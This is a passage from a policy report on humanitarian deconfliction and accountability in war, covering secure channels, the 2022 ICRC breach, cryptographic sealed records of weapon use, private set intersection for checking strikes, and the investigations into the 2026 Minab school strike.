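| Ordinary email | The companies or offices that run the mail servers | Address | Messages can arrive late or not at all, as in Kunduz |
| Encrypted messaging app | Nobody, unless someone gets into a phone | A key on the phone, if the users compared check codes | Needs a working network and a clean phone |
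| CATALINK, as designed | Nobody, unless someone gets into a device | Keys exchanged in person | Doesn't exist yet |

For a small aid organisation, an encrypted app is probably the best of these choices because staff already know how to use it. Apps differ in how much a stolen key exposes. Signal keeps replacing its keys, whereas X's XChat encrypted every message with the recipient's long-term key, according to Cryptography Engineering's *A bit more on Twitter/X's new encrypted messaging*. Someone who recorded a year of XChat messages to one recipient and then stole that recipient's key could have read all of them.

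None of these apps works when the network is down, however strong its encryption. On 27 October 2023, telephone and internet services in Gaza failed almost completely for about a day and a half, and the Palestine Red Crescent said it had lost contact with its operations room and its teams there. Satellite phones and radios provide another route, but jammers can block those too. According to the founding report on CATALINK, commercial wireless and satellite networks use narrow, well-known frequency bands, which cheap equipment can drown out. It is less clear how often jamming has cut aid workers off from armed forces.

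Jamming can also corrupt a message without blocking it. If someone interferes with a convoy's GPS, its tracker may report a position several kilometres off, and the encrypted link will deliver it with a valid signature. A driver who also reports landmarks by voice or text can help the liaison office notice the error.

Both sides need to agree, while the network still works, on what each will do if messages stop. A convoy could stop at the next safe place if it has heard nothing for 30 minutes. An armed force could treat every notified site as still in use until it hears otherwise, and postpone attacks near a convoy's last known route. Without such a rule, each side has to guess what the silence means. In an exercise that the Institute for Security and Technology ran in Geneva in February 2026, players acted as leaders of four fictional nuclear powers. Broken undersea cables and further failures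 left them increasingly unable to tell deliberate deception from accidental breakdown.

### The break-in at the Red Cross

A channel can also leak at its ends, where people store what they have received. On 18 January 2022 the ICRC found that intruders had broken into servers holding personal data on more than 515,000 people, including missing people, their families and detainees (ICRC, 2022). The intruders had been there for 70 days, since 9 November. They got in through a known flaw that the ICRC had not yet patched and disguised themselves as legitimate users and administrators, which gave them access to the data even though it was encrypted.

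After the intrusion, the ICRC shut down the systems that the Red Cross and Red Crescent used to reunite families. It had said that this work brought 12 missing people back together with their families on an average day. The ICRC doesn't know who the intruders were or what they wanted. They deleted nothing and demanded no ransom. The ICRC had to assume that they had copied the data, but by June 2022 it was not aware that anyone had published or sold them.

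By then the systems were back in use. The ICRC had added a second login check, improved how it detects intruders, and hired outside testers to try to break in before the relaunch. It also changed how it finds and repairs flaws, and sped up a security programme it had started a year earlier. Because the ICRC keeps its systems separate, the break-in had not spread to other servers.

The ICRC's account doesn't mention lists of sites shared with armed forces, but such a list could leak in the same way. Encryption protects the list on its way to a liaison office, but the staff there have to be able to read it, so anyone who takes over a staff member's account can read it too. Deleting each convoy's route after it arrives would limit the damage from a leak, but investigators may need the route later. An aid organisation could instead move old notices to an archive with no internet connection and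 give daily users access only to current ones.

### Faked voices and messages

AI can now imitate a known person's voice, face or writing style well enough to deceive people in a hurry. Steins (*Securing the Signal*, 2025) warns that even one convincing fake could trigger a military response in a crisis, and cites a fake video of the mayor of Kyiv. The Institute for Security and Technology also cites a Russian prankster who convinced Andrzej Duda, then Poland's president, that he was speaking to the UN secretary-general. The Institute lists this under deepfakes but gives no evidence that the prankster used AI. The prankster may have managed it through skilled imitation alone, so a check that only looks for signs of AI would miss some impostors.

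Steins recommends building biometric checks into crisis devices. He rates iris scans as secure and hard to misuse, but somewhat difficult to introduce across states. Fingerprints do nearly as well and are easier to introduce. He gives voiceprints only a medium score for security and considers their risk of misuse high, which makes sense now that software can copy voices. These ratings are relative judgements, without measured error rates.

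Biometrics suit a president better than a duty office, where officers work in shifts. A system that accepted only one officer would repeat the problem at Deir ez-Zor, where a Russian caller waited for his usual contact while the bombing went on. Knowing that a call comes from A's operations centre matters more than knowing which officer is speaking. A key stored in the centre's device shows that the call comes from there, and a password or fingerprint can stop an outsider from using the device.

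A clinic without special equipment can make impersonation much harder. If someone calls claiming to be from A's liaison office, the clinic can hang up and call back on a number it received in person. Both sides can also agree on a different code word for each call, so that recording one call doesn't help with the next. Steins similarly suggests preset codes for specific messages, such as "No launch detected". A code on paper works even when AI can copy every voice in the office, but staff have to keep the list safe and remember to use it under fire.

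Such checks must not delay the response to a warning when obeying a false one would do little harm. Calling back takes perhaps two minutes, and the clinic can stop the tanker first and verify afterwards. A rule to pause an attack before verifying a warning would work the same way, and would have helped in Kunduz. B could exploit the rule with false alarms, so the pause would have to be short, and an officer would have to be able to end it if the check failed.

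### What encryption cannot fix

A valid signature on the message "we do not control aircraft 317" proves that A's operations centre sent it, but is no evidence that the message is true. Authentication may even help a liar, because a receiver who has just seen the device confirm the sender may be less inclined to question the content. Steins writes that Russia came to use its line with US forces in Syria for ambiguous threats, after which each side doubted the sincerity of what it heard there. Stronger encryption would not have resolved that doubt, because it would only have confirmed who was making the threats.

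Encryption cannot make a party answer, either. David Helvey, a former Pentagon official, told the Geneva workshop that even the most resilient military line will fail if a party hesitates to respond. Participants in the 2023 workshop thought hotlines stop being useful once a government has decided on war, since it is unlikely to use one to announce its plans. Steins proposes voluntary standards, such as staffing the lines around the clock and keeping messages free of threats. These could embarrass a government that stays silent, but it could still decide that silence is to its advantage.

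CATALINK would send the sender a read receipt only after the recipient's device had decrypted the message. If the line passed its last test an hour ago and no receipt arrives within five minutes, A should try another office or warn the clinic directly. But a receipt shows only that the message reached one office, which was not enough in Kunduz.

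## Can a party prove how a weapon was used without giving away secrets?

State C can use the signature on A's account of the lost drone to confirm who wrote it. To check whether the account is true, C would need files that A keeps secret, such as the drone's instructions, flight log and video. A won't hand these over in the middle of a war. With cryptography, A can instead fix the contents of the files on the day of the incident and reveal a small part of them months later. This prevents only some kinds of cheating.

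### Why inspectors can't simply look for autonomy

Arms inspectors mostly check things they can count or measure. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that inspectors could tell the two missiles apart by measuring neutrons. Inspectors have no instrument that can detect whether a weapon is autonomous.

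The same drone can attack on an operator's command or autonomously. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, considers it practically impossible to confirm in advance that an uncrewed weapon cannot attack by itself. Armed forces would regard an inspection of their control software as much too intrusive. Even if an inspection found nothing, they could upload software capable of autonomous attack soon afterwards. Hardware gives only hints. A drone with neither a cockpit nor a radio link is presumably autonomous, but, as Gubrud noted in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* (2014), having a link does not prove that the drone needs it to attack.

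States also disagree about what needs to be verified. A paragraph in the draft before the Geneva expert group in September 2026 called for human control and judgment, and Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep it. Turkey joined the consensus but did not accept that "control" means constant direct human control, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. On Turkey's reading, a record might only have to prove that the weapon stayed within limits an officer had approved, while a stricter reading would require proof that a person chose each target.

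### Sealed records of each attack

*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) proposes that a weapon's owner keep evidence of human control over each attack, which an international treaty organisation can check if an attack looks suspicious. This avoids the software problem, because nobody has to prove that the weapon lacks an autonomous mode.

The control console records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands given, and codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander. The state keeps this record. A separate recorder, which Gubrud and Altmann call a "glass box" because its design is open to everyone, runs the record through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short code of fixed length. The recorder stores this code with the time. If anyone later changes a single bit of the record,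 it no longer matches the code. Inspectors collect the codes on periodic visits, and anyone who stole all of them would learn nothing useful.

A second glass box on the weapon records when it fires. If the console's box records the engagement command at 09:41:05 and the weapon's box records a missile launch at 09:41:07, that order is consistent with human control. If the launch came at 09:41:03, the weapon fired before anyone told it to. This comparison only works if the two clocks agree to within a second or so. The console also sends its code to the weapon immediately after the command, which shows that the two were in contact.

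In his 2024 version, Altmann adds that the organisation would ask for the full records once they no longer affect the fighting, after some months but probably not much more than a year. It could pick attacks at random or follow up suspicions, for example if a weapon reacted faster than a person could, or a swarm split into more groups than the available operators could have steered. Altmann expects the added cost to be negligible because armed forces already record their remote-controlled attacks, but he acknowledges that cheating still needs systematic study.

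An operator can obey a prompt without judging the target, and the video of the operator's hands would look much the same as if they had studied it. Inspectors could check how long the target was on the screen, and a unit whose operators always approved within three seconds would need to explain why.

The scheme also needs a working link between console and weapon, so it does not suit A's drone, which kept searching for targets after it lost contact. For such a weapon, the most useful record is the one showing the limits an officer approved before launch. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for building legal rules into automated systems, includes a log that, once the link returns, matches each automated verdict to the officer who approved the plan. If the drone crashes before then, the log may be lost, and investigators will have only the record A made before launch.

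### One code for 1,024 records

Cryptographers call a code that fixes a record without revealing it a commitment. To commit to a record, A picks a random number r and publishes

c = H(record, r)

where H is the hash function. To open the commitment later, A shows the record and r, and anyone can compute the code again and compare. With a sound hash function and a code of 256 bits, A would need about 2¹²⁸ tries to prepare two different records with the same code, which is far beyond any computer.

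The random number r prevents an enemy from guessing the record. Suppose a record contained only the minute of the attack and its position, given as one of a million grid squares. With 1,440 minutes in a day, there would be 1.44 billion possible records for that day, and a computer testing ten million a second could try them all in under two and a half minutes. When the record also includes r, the enemy has to guess that too, which is infeasible if r has 256 bits.

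Publishing a separate code for every attack would reveal how often A attacks. A can avoid this by combining the codes in a tree. It hashes the codes of 1,024 records in pairs to get 512 new codes, hashes those in pairs to get 256, and continues until one code is left after ten rounds. A publishes only that one. To prove later that record 6 was in the tree, A shows the record, its random number and ten other codes. The inspector computes the code of record 6, combines it with the other ten in turn, and checks that the result matches the published code.

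| Step | A supplies the code for records | The inspector computes the code for records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5–6 |
| 2 | 7–8 | 5–8 |
| 3 | 1–4 | 1–8 |
| 4 | 9–16 | 1–16 |
| 5 to 9 | 17–32, 33–64, 65–128, 129–256, 257–512 | 1–32, and so on up to 1–512 |
| 10 | 513–1,024 | 1–1,024 |

If the last result equals the published code, record 6 was in the tree and nobody has changed it since. The ten codes take up 320 bytes and do not reveal what the other 1,023 records contain.

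The date needs separate proof. If C notes when it received the published code, that shows A had written the records by then. In *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018), the inspectors supply a random number that must go into the record, so A cannot have computed the code before it received the number.

Each side may also suspect a hidden weakness in the other's hash function. Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, therefore compute an American and a Russian hash and join the results. Swapping a record would then require defeating both functions. Joining the hashes protects secrecy less well, because a leak in either one could be enough to reveal information about the record.

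### What the code leaves open

The code proves that the record A opens is the one A committed to, but not that the record was true or that A committed to all its records. A may also have flown other drones without a recorder.

A could also commit to two sets of instructions, one that keeps the drone ten kilometres from the border and another that sends it across. It could then load the second and, after the attack, reveal the first as proof of an accident. To prevent this, the drone's own recorder would have to hash the instructions A loads, and each flight would need a number that A can use only once. Otherwise, sealed instructions would be weak evidence of a malfunction.

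Sequence numbers also expose missing records. If a recorder counts every firing, a jump from 411 to 413 means record 412 is missing. Inspectors can also compare the number of records with ammunition stocks. If A received 1,100 missiles, has 60 left and shows 1,024 records, it has 16 missiles to account for. This comparison misses any missiles A acquired in secret, and A may not want to reveal how few it has left.

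The tree that Philippe and colleagues designed for a declaration of North Korea's nuclear sites offers another remedy for omissions. They lay a grid of 151,200 points over the country and give each point its own entry in the tree, which commits North Korea either to a description of the site there or to "nothing". If the United States suspects an undeclared site, North Korea opens only the entry for that point. An armed force could use a grid of places and hours in the same way. When witnesses report a drone strike, the force opens the entry for that place and hour. If the entry is "nothing", the force must either admit the omission or deny that the drone was its own. This method would not expose attacks that nobody reports.

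Besides investigating suspicious attacks, inspectors could check a quota of records at random, as Gubrud suggested. If ten of the 1,024 records describe attacks that no person approved, opening 50 at random would turn up at least one about 40 per cent of the time, and opening 100 would do so about 64 per cent of the time. That could deter such attacks, but only if the records are accurate, because a record that was false from the start passes every check.

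A tamper-resistant recorder makes false entries harder to create by taking its data directly from the camera and the trigger. But the drone belongs to A, whose engineers can spend years looking for a way to tamper with the recorder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that states might spend billions of dollars to defeat verification. A could also feed the recorder a fake picture without tampering with the recorder itself.

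In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider AI chips with an extra processor that can make checkable claims about what the chip has done or will do. They think drones might carry such chips but call the idea "still quite speculative". It is unclear how to stop an owner from swapping the chip for an unrestricted one when war breaks out, and existing tamper protection may not be good enough. They suggest that each bloc build the protective casing for the other's chips, which would give the builder a strong reason to make it secure.

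Inspectors can check that recorders work and that their seals are intact, but only on the weapons they get to see. During a war, A would be very unlikely to let B's officers onto an air base, so the inspectors would have to be neutral.

Outside evidence does not depend on A's cooperation. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, suggests measuring how fast drones react, observing how large groups adapt to events, and taking apart recovered drones. If a drone has no means of receiving commands, it probably operated autonomously, and if it has no specialised AI chip, it probably did not. However, drones on preset GPS routes can look like a swarm that makes its own decisions, and a military drone may destroy itself or have encrypted memory. Such evidence is most useful for contradicting a false record, and is rarely enough on its own to show who chose the target.

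### Checking a target against a hidden list

Secrecy causes a similar problem before a strike, when an aid organisation may withhold its coordinates for fear of attack, as some did in Syria. Private set intersection lets two parties find which entries their lists share without showing each other the rest. In an example from NIST, the US standards agency, Alice has the letters of "private" and Bob has the letters of "secret", and Alice learns only that they share r, t and e.

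Researchers have studied such methods for other purposes. *Real-Time Privacy-Preserving Collision Detection for UAVs using PSI* (Van de Haterd, 2026) investigates whether drones could use private set intersection to avoid collisions without sharing their routes. *High-precision Secure Computation of Satellite Collision Probabilities* (Hemenway, Lu and colleagues, 2016) uses a related technique to address the same problem for satellites. Nobody seems to have published a proposal for checking strikes this way, so what follows is only an illustration.

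A list of hashed locations would not be secret enough. Gaza covers about 365 square kilometres, or 36,500 squares of 100 by 100 metres. An armed force could hash every square in less than a second and see which hashes appear on the list. Some aid organisations share hashed data about the people they help, and *xDup* (Rausch, Chatel and Lueks, 2026) warns that this practice has the same weakness.

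In private set intersection, each side also picks a secret number. Suppose an aid organisation has sites in squares 4, 9 and 13, and the armed force plans a strike on square 9. The force picks 3, the organisation picks 5, and both work with remainders after division by 23.

1. The force raises 9 to the power of 3 and sends the remainder, 16.
2. The organisation raises 16 to the power of 5 and returns the remainder, 6.
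3. The organisation raises its own squares to the power of 5 and sends the remainders, 12, 8 and 4, in random order.
4. The force raises these to the power of 3 and gets 3, 6 and 18.

The 6 appears in both results, so the planned strike would hit a protected square. The order of the powers makes no difference, as in the key exchange between two hostile offices. The organisation has seen only the number 16, and the force has seen only disguised versions of the other two squares. A real system would hash the squares first and use much larger numbers. Here only the force learns the result. It could share the result with the organisation, but few commanders would want to disclose that they had planned to strike a clinic.

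The method finds only exact matches, so a strike just outside a protected square would pass the check. The force should therefore test the eight surrounding squares too. Speed should not be a problem, because checking nine squares against a few hundred sites is a far smaller task than the one Rausch and colleagues built their system for. Their system finds people who have registered for aid with more than one organisation, and a comparison involving lists of up to about 100,000 people took three hours on synthetic data.

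The bigger problem is that every answer reveals something about the list. Rausch and colleagues point out that someone who takes over one aid office could try likely names until they had reconstructed another organisation's database, and that only a limit on the rate of queries can contain the damage. For strikes, that limit would have to be high. US forces averaged 340 strikes a day early in the 2026 campaign in Iran. A force that planned that many and tested nine squares for each would need 3,060 queries a day, enough to test every square in Gaza in 12 days.

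Limiting matches would probably work better than limiting queries. An honest force should rarely plan a strike on a clinic, so the system could stop answering after, say, three matches in a week until a neutral reviewer had checked the plans. The reviewer would have to see the matches, which the armed force may not like. The force could also commit to each strike plan before testing it, so inspectors could later check that its queries came from real plans.

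A hidden list can also conceal abuse by the other side. If an armed group made an aid worker add an ammunition store, the force could not see that entry. It would see the number of entries, so it would at least have reason to question a jump from 200 to 2,000. As with any list, a target's absence from it does not mean the target may be attacked.

### What nuclear inspection suggests

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with the conflict between proof and secrecy for decades. Under one method, called managed access, the host lets inspectors into a sensitive building but may cover equipment, put away papers and switch off screens. The host then has to answer the inspectors' questions in some other way. Scientists have also worked on ways to confirm that a warhead is genuine without learning its design. The Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads* quotes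 one team whose method needs no electronics or software to protect the secret information.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure in the strongest nuclear inspection system of each type he examined. The United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Under weaker, earlier systems, inspectors who concentrated on declared sites repeatedly missed secret ones, and Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections. Sealed engagement records would also miss secret weapons, since they cover only those that a state has registered. In the nuclear case, tips from intelligence agencies helped to address this problem.

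Baker also notes that each of the strongest systems followed a weaker one. The superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before they accepted inspections of long-range ones, where more was at stake. States could similarly start by testing recorders on one type of patrol drone in peacetime.

Perry and Zhukov's system for tracking nuclear warheads is probably the closest model for weapon records. Each warhead has a "passport", a chain of entries recording events such as moves and repairs. Every entry includes a code computed from the previous entry, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. With each entry, the owner sends a zero-knowledge proof, a short mathematical demonstration that the entry follows the treaty's rules, without revealing what it contains. Their team showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023.

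If a blizzard delays a train and the warhead it carries arrives later than the rules allow, the owner cannot produce the normal proof and has to mark the entry as an exception and explain it. The other side can accept the explanation or take it to a joint commission. The same procedure could be used for a drone that lost its link and crossed a border.

In tests, each proof took about 37 minutes to prepare and less than 25 milliseconds to check. If the rules for drone attacks were about as complex as those tested, a force that carried out 340 attacks a day would need nine computers like the one used in the tests, running around the clock.

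The proofs are only as reliable as the data behind them. Perry and Zhukov expect the American and Russian warhead databases to be accurate because a country that loses track of its warheads endangers itself. That argument is much weaker for records of attacks. A commander whose unit has hit a clinic has good reason to want an inaccurate record, and the inaccuracy does not endanger his own side.

The politics are also less favourable than they were in the 1990s. Uppsala University (2026) counted 17 new agreements with independent verification in that decade and none in the 2000s. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

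### Would any record give too much away?

Armed forces have good reason to worry about such records. Video from an attack shows how much detail a drone's cameras capture at night and how close the drone has to fly. Several records together might show that the drone's software fails to detect vehicles under netting, and the enemy would soon start hiding its vehicles that way.

Some of this is easy to prevent. If A publishes one code a day for a tree that always has 1,024 places, and fills the unused places with random numbers, nobody can tell a quiet day from an offensive. A can also reveal part of a record. Perry and Zhukov hide each field with its own random number, so A could show the time of the command and the operator's code while keeping the video hidden.

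However, Perry and Zhukov show that opening some fields can reveal what is in others. If an entry shows that a warhead did not move, the reader also knows where it was before. Similarly, opening two of a drone's positions from ten minutes apart would indicate its speed.

Waiting a year protects plans and positions, but not the capabilities of a camera that stays in service for twenty years. A form of managed access is better for video. A neutral examiner watches it on A's premises and reports only whether a person selected the target. Both A and C would have to trust that examiner.

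A may still refuse to open a record, saying it would expose a sensor, and outsiders could not tell whether that was the real reason. A treaty could allow each state a few refusals a year, after which it would have to admit an examiner. States that want to keep their secrets might still join, because a sealed record can also clear them. In 2021 a UN report alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had hunted down retreating soldiers in Libya. The head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied that anyone had used it that way, as Kallenborn recounts. A sealed record from the drone's operators might have settled the dispute.

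Altmann suggests that states could begin without waiting for a treaty, through a voluntary arrangement in which a trusted intermediary holds the codes and confirms on request that a record is authentic. Promises about places and times are the easiest to start with. A could show that it had told the drone to stay ten kilometres from the border by opening only the boundary it had loaded and perhaps part of the flight log. Showing that an operator had properly judged a target would mean opening the video, which is the part A most wants to keep secret.

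## After a strike, who gets the records and who investigates?

Sealed records are useful only if someone can later make their owner open them. After the US strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, nobody outside the US government had that power. American officials apparently understood within days why the strike had hit a school, but nine months later there was still no sign that the Pentagon had published its findings.

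There is no evidence that US forces used an autonomous weapon in Minab. They hit the school with Tomahawk cruise missiles, which fly to coordinates that people give them. *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026), an Associated Press (AP) report in The Korea Times, says UN-appointed experts concluded that the school building "was the intended point of impact". The missiles therefore did not stray, and if AI contributed, it did so when planners chose the target. US forces used the decision-support system Maven throughout the campaign.

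### What US agencies knew about the building

The school building was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base. *When Intelligence Fails*, Just Security's legal analysis of the strike, reports that between 2013 and 2016 the building was fenced off from the base and given three public entrances and a sports field painted on the asphalt. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies target data to CENTCOM, the US command for the region, continued to list the building as part of the base.

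A US government analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before the strike, a US official told the AP in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). The discovery did not reach the people who prepared the targets. A separate surveillance tool had also detected the changes at the site, but this never reached the target database, according to a CNN source in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

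The databases carried warnings that information on possible targets in Iran was badly out of date. Senior commanders bypassed those warnings and approved the strikes, according to a CNN report on the website of KEYT, a Californian broadcaster. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in the rush to supply targets for the start of the war.

Some details still conflict. In March, one person familiar with the strike told *The Washington Post* that the building was on the target list as a factory, and another mentioned an arms depot nearby (report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Neither description quite matches a building listed as part of a naval base. The target file would resolve this, but it is secret.

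Humanitarian notification would probably not have saved the school. Aid organisations mostly submit notices about their own sites, and a notice about the school would have had to pass through the same agencies that had already lost the analyst's discovery.

### From the first morning to the unpublished report

Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 that morning. Teachers in Minab phoned parents on landlines and asked them to collect their children, and at 10:15 state media announced that all schools in the country were closing. The missiles struck sometime between 10:00 and 10:45. Just Security describes three hits on the compound, the second on a prayer room where the principal had moved the pupils. The AP could not establish how many munitions hit the school itself.

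The table lists what happened next. The dates come mainly from the AP's reconstruction, Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026), a CNN report in Egypt Independent, and Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), which is openly hostile to the US administration but links to its sources.

| 2026 | Inside the US government | In public |
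|---|---|---|
| 28 February | The military knows it has struck targets nearby and almost at once has evidence that it hit the school's site | Iran blames the United States |
| Early March | Officials work out that old data caused the mistake | Reuters reports on 5 March that US forces were probably responsible. President Trump blames Iran |
| March | A general from outside CENTCOM takes over the inquiry | *The New York Times* reports the preliminary finding on 11 March |
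| April | The general submits a first version of the report, and CENTCOM keeps it | Nothing until lawmakers disclose this later |
| May | CENTCOM still has the report | Its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, tells Congress that the inquiry is "complex" |
| June | The government leaves the UN experts' requests for information unanswered | Trump says: "I don't think it was us" |
| July | The Pentagon calls the investigation "ongoing" | More than two dozen senators ask for the findings within a week |
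| September | The State Department dismisses the UN experts' report as not credible | The experts publish it |
| October | Advisers to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, tell staff that the report will stay closed until after the elections on 3 November | Bloomberg reports this, with some of the findings |

The public learned of each American finding through a leak. The leaks were fairly consistent about the old data, but readers could not check them, and the president kept contradicting them. CENTCOM had run the strikes and commissioned the investigation, and according to the AP it was then reviewing the findings. A general from outside the command could make the inquiry more independent but had no power to publish its findings.

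The Pentagon also delayed a separate intelligence review. After a serious error of this kind, intelligence staff normally examine in detail how the wrong information got into the target file. CNN reported in July that they had not done so, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The DIA had taken part only in a more superficial first review. A detailed review might have helped other people in Iran, because the war was continuing and, if one entry was ten years old, others probably were too.

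### Did people or software make the mistake?

In March most of the reporting suggested that people were responsible for the strike. *The New York Times* wrote on 11 March that the strike probably reflected a human error common in wartime. Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian casualties, republished the article. A week later Albergotti (2026) gave the fullest version of this view in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, an article for the news site Semafor based on accounts from former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign.

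Albergotti's sources describe a target list that people had compiled over decades. Planners mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the base in Minab was fixed and would have been on the list long before the war. Reviewers normally check each target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they can ask for image-recognition software to compare new satellite pictures with old ones. It is unclear whether anyone asked for this in Minab. Albergotti argues that software would probably have caught the mistake, since even a simple internet search turned up the school.

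On 15 October Bloomberg reported that the unpublished investigation blamed flawed intelligence, outdated images and an overreliance on AI, according to Crust News. Both this account and Semafor's could be accurate, though they appear to conflict. People may have left the old label in the database, and others may then have trusted software that repeated it. Just Security raised this possibility in the spring, warning that a system like Maven might have "laundered" an old mistake by making it look like fresh analysis. Or "overreliance" may mean that the software produced targets faster than people could check them. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reported in late November that former officials thought the systems had largely worked as programmed but the people behind them could not keep up.

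Bloomberg's account should carry more weight than Semafor's on this point because it describes the investigators' conclusions rather than what outsiders and former officials believed three weeks after the strike. But a phrase from an unpublished report does not show which program handled the target or what a reviewer saw on the screen. Until those details are public, the cautious conclusion is that outdated data caused the strike and that AI may have made the outdated data harder to notice.

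### The dead and the legal findings

Counts of the dead differ by about twenty.

| Who counted | Deaths in Minab |
|---|---|
| Iranian officials, as Stewart and Ali reported | More than 175 |
| Iranian state media | 168 |
| Airwars | 157 to 168 |
| The prosecutor in Minab | 156 |

The prosecutor's figure consists of 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. Of the pupils, 73 were boys, although many reports refer to a girls' school. Airwars spent months matching names from public sources and identified 157 people, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. It estimated that another 95 to 111 people were injured. The UN experts counted at least 178 dead in two strikes, apparently including 22 in the city of Lamerd, which leaves 156 for Minab. The higher figures date from the first days, when rescuers were still recovering body parts. A toll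 of 156 to 168 therefore seems most likely.

The UN experts belong to a fact-finding mission on Iran that the Human Rights Council, the UN's main human rights body, created in 2022. In September they found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. They considered the school "clearly identifiable" and said the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), a Reuters report published by Ynet, described this as a finding of recklessness. The mission also concluded that Iran's authorities had committed crimes against humanity against civilians, including murder and torture. The United States says it never intentionally targets civilians, and CENTCOM denies responsibility for the strike in Lamerd.

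Just Security had reached a more lenient conclusion before the report appeared. It considered the strike a probable breach of humanitarian law because the planners had not done everything feasible to check the target. But a war crime under the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, normally requires intent and knowledge, and relying on an outdated database entry falls well short of that standard.

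The disagreement depends mainly on whether recklessness is enough, which some international judges have held it can be, but also on what the commanders knew. Just Security said command responsibility would be hard to establish without evidence that the commanders had received a specific warning about the building. The warnings CNN later described were about old data in general. A commander who ignored such a warning took a risk with every target on the list, without knowing that this one was a school. "Reasonable grounds" is also a lower standard than a criminal court would apply, and the experts had no access to the American records.

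### How outsiders can submit evidence

A family in Minab, a hospital or an NGO might know within an hour that a strike has killed civilians. They can report this to an armed force in several ways, but most give them no right to an answer.

| Route | Who can start it | Can it compel the armed force to provide records? | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| NGO investigation | The NGO | No | Whatever the NGO publishes |
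| Report to the armed force | Anyone who can reach the right office | Its own investigators can | Whatever the force releases |
| Parliamentary inquiry | Lawmakers | Sometimes, if a majority wants it | Often a report or hearing |
| UN fact-finding mission | States on the Human Rights Council | No | Normally the full report |
| International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission | A party to the conflict, usually with the other side's consent | No | Findings only if all parties agree |

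NGOs have become good at establishing what happened in a strike without visiting the site. For its March 2026 investigation, Amnesty International (2026) compared official statements with media reports and interviewed a teacher, a Minab resident and a human rights defender, all outside Iran. Iran's internet shutdown prevented it from speaking directly to witnesses and families, and relatives also feared punishment if they talked to foreigners. Such investigations can show which weapon hit a building and who died, but rarely why the planners chose that building.

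An NGO that wants a military to act on its report has to make the report easy to match to a strike. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, according to O'Connor. If the strikes were evenly spread, a report that gives only the time, to within an hour either way, would fit about 83 of them. Adding coordinates, which Airwars tries to establish for each case, would usually leave one or two. Photographs of missile fragments can then rule out another country's weapon.

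Even good evidence may get little response. During the war against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, the US-led coalition accepted reports from outsiders and regularly published which ones it considered credible. It acknowledged about 1,400 civilian deaths, while Airwars estimated at least 8,000. Some of the gap reflects uncertainty about who fired. But the coalition also rejected reports because it could not find a matching strike in its own logs, which were sometimes incomplete.

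The Pentagon tried to improve this with an action plan on civilian harm in 2022. An instruction in 2023 told commands to consider information from outside the military and to judge whether it was more likely than not that civilians had been harmed. Congress had also directed the Pentagon to create a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. When Hegseth took over in 2025, he greatly reduced the centre's staff. In the AP's reconstruction, Wes Bryant, who headed the centre's assessments of civilian harm, said the cuts stopped its work on updating no-strike lists. He said people at the Pentagon had long known that the list was out of date.

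Hegseth has also moved to repeal the military's requirements on civilian protection, according to a congressional resolution cited by Crust News. An NGO can still write to CENTCOM, but it is unclear how many people remain to read its reports or whether anyone will reply. With fewer staff, more reports will probably fail because of small errors, such as a misspelled village name, that an experienced analyst could have corrected with a phone call.

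Lawmakers are in a better position to insist on answers. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress asked Hegseth in March how far US forces had used AI in the strikes on Iran, and in July the senators demanded an unclassified report and a plan to prevent a repetition. Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Senate's armed services and intelligence committees, told the AP that Congress had received too little information. The Pentagon was not obliged to answer the senators' letter, and their deadline passed without a published report. A committee can summon witnesses and demand documents, but normally only if the majority party agrees.

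### UN missions and the commission that needs consent

The Iran mission could begin work quickly because the Human Rights Council had already created it, to examine Iran's repression of protesters rather than American air strikes. In another war, states might first have to vote to create a mission, and by then logs and witnesses could be gone. The mission interviewed 73 people and used satellite images, photographs and video. Iran left nearly three dozen of its requests unanswered, and the United States did not respond to its June requests for information and meetings. The mission's report is not binding, but courts could use it later.

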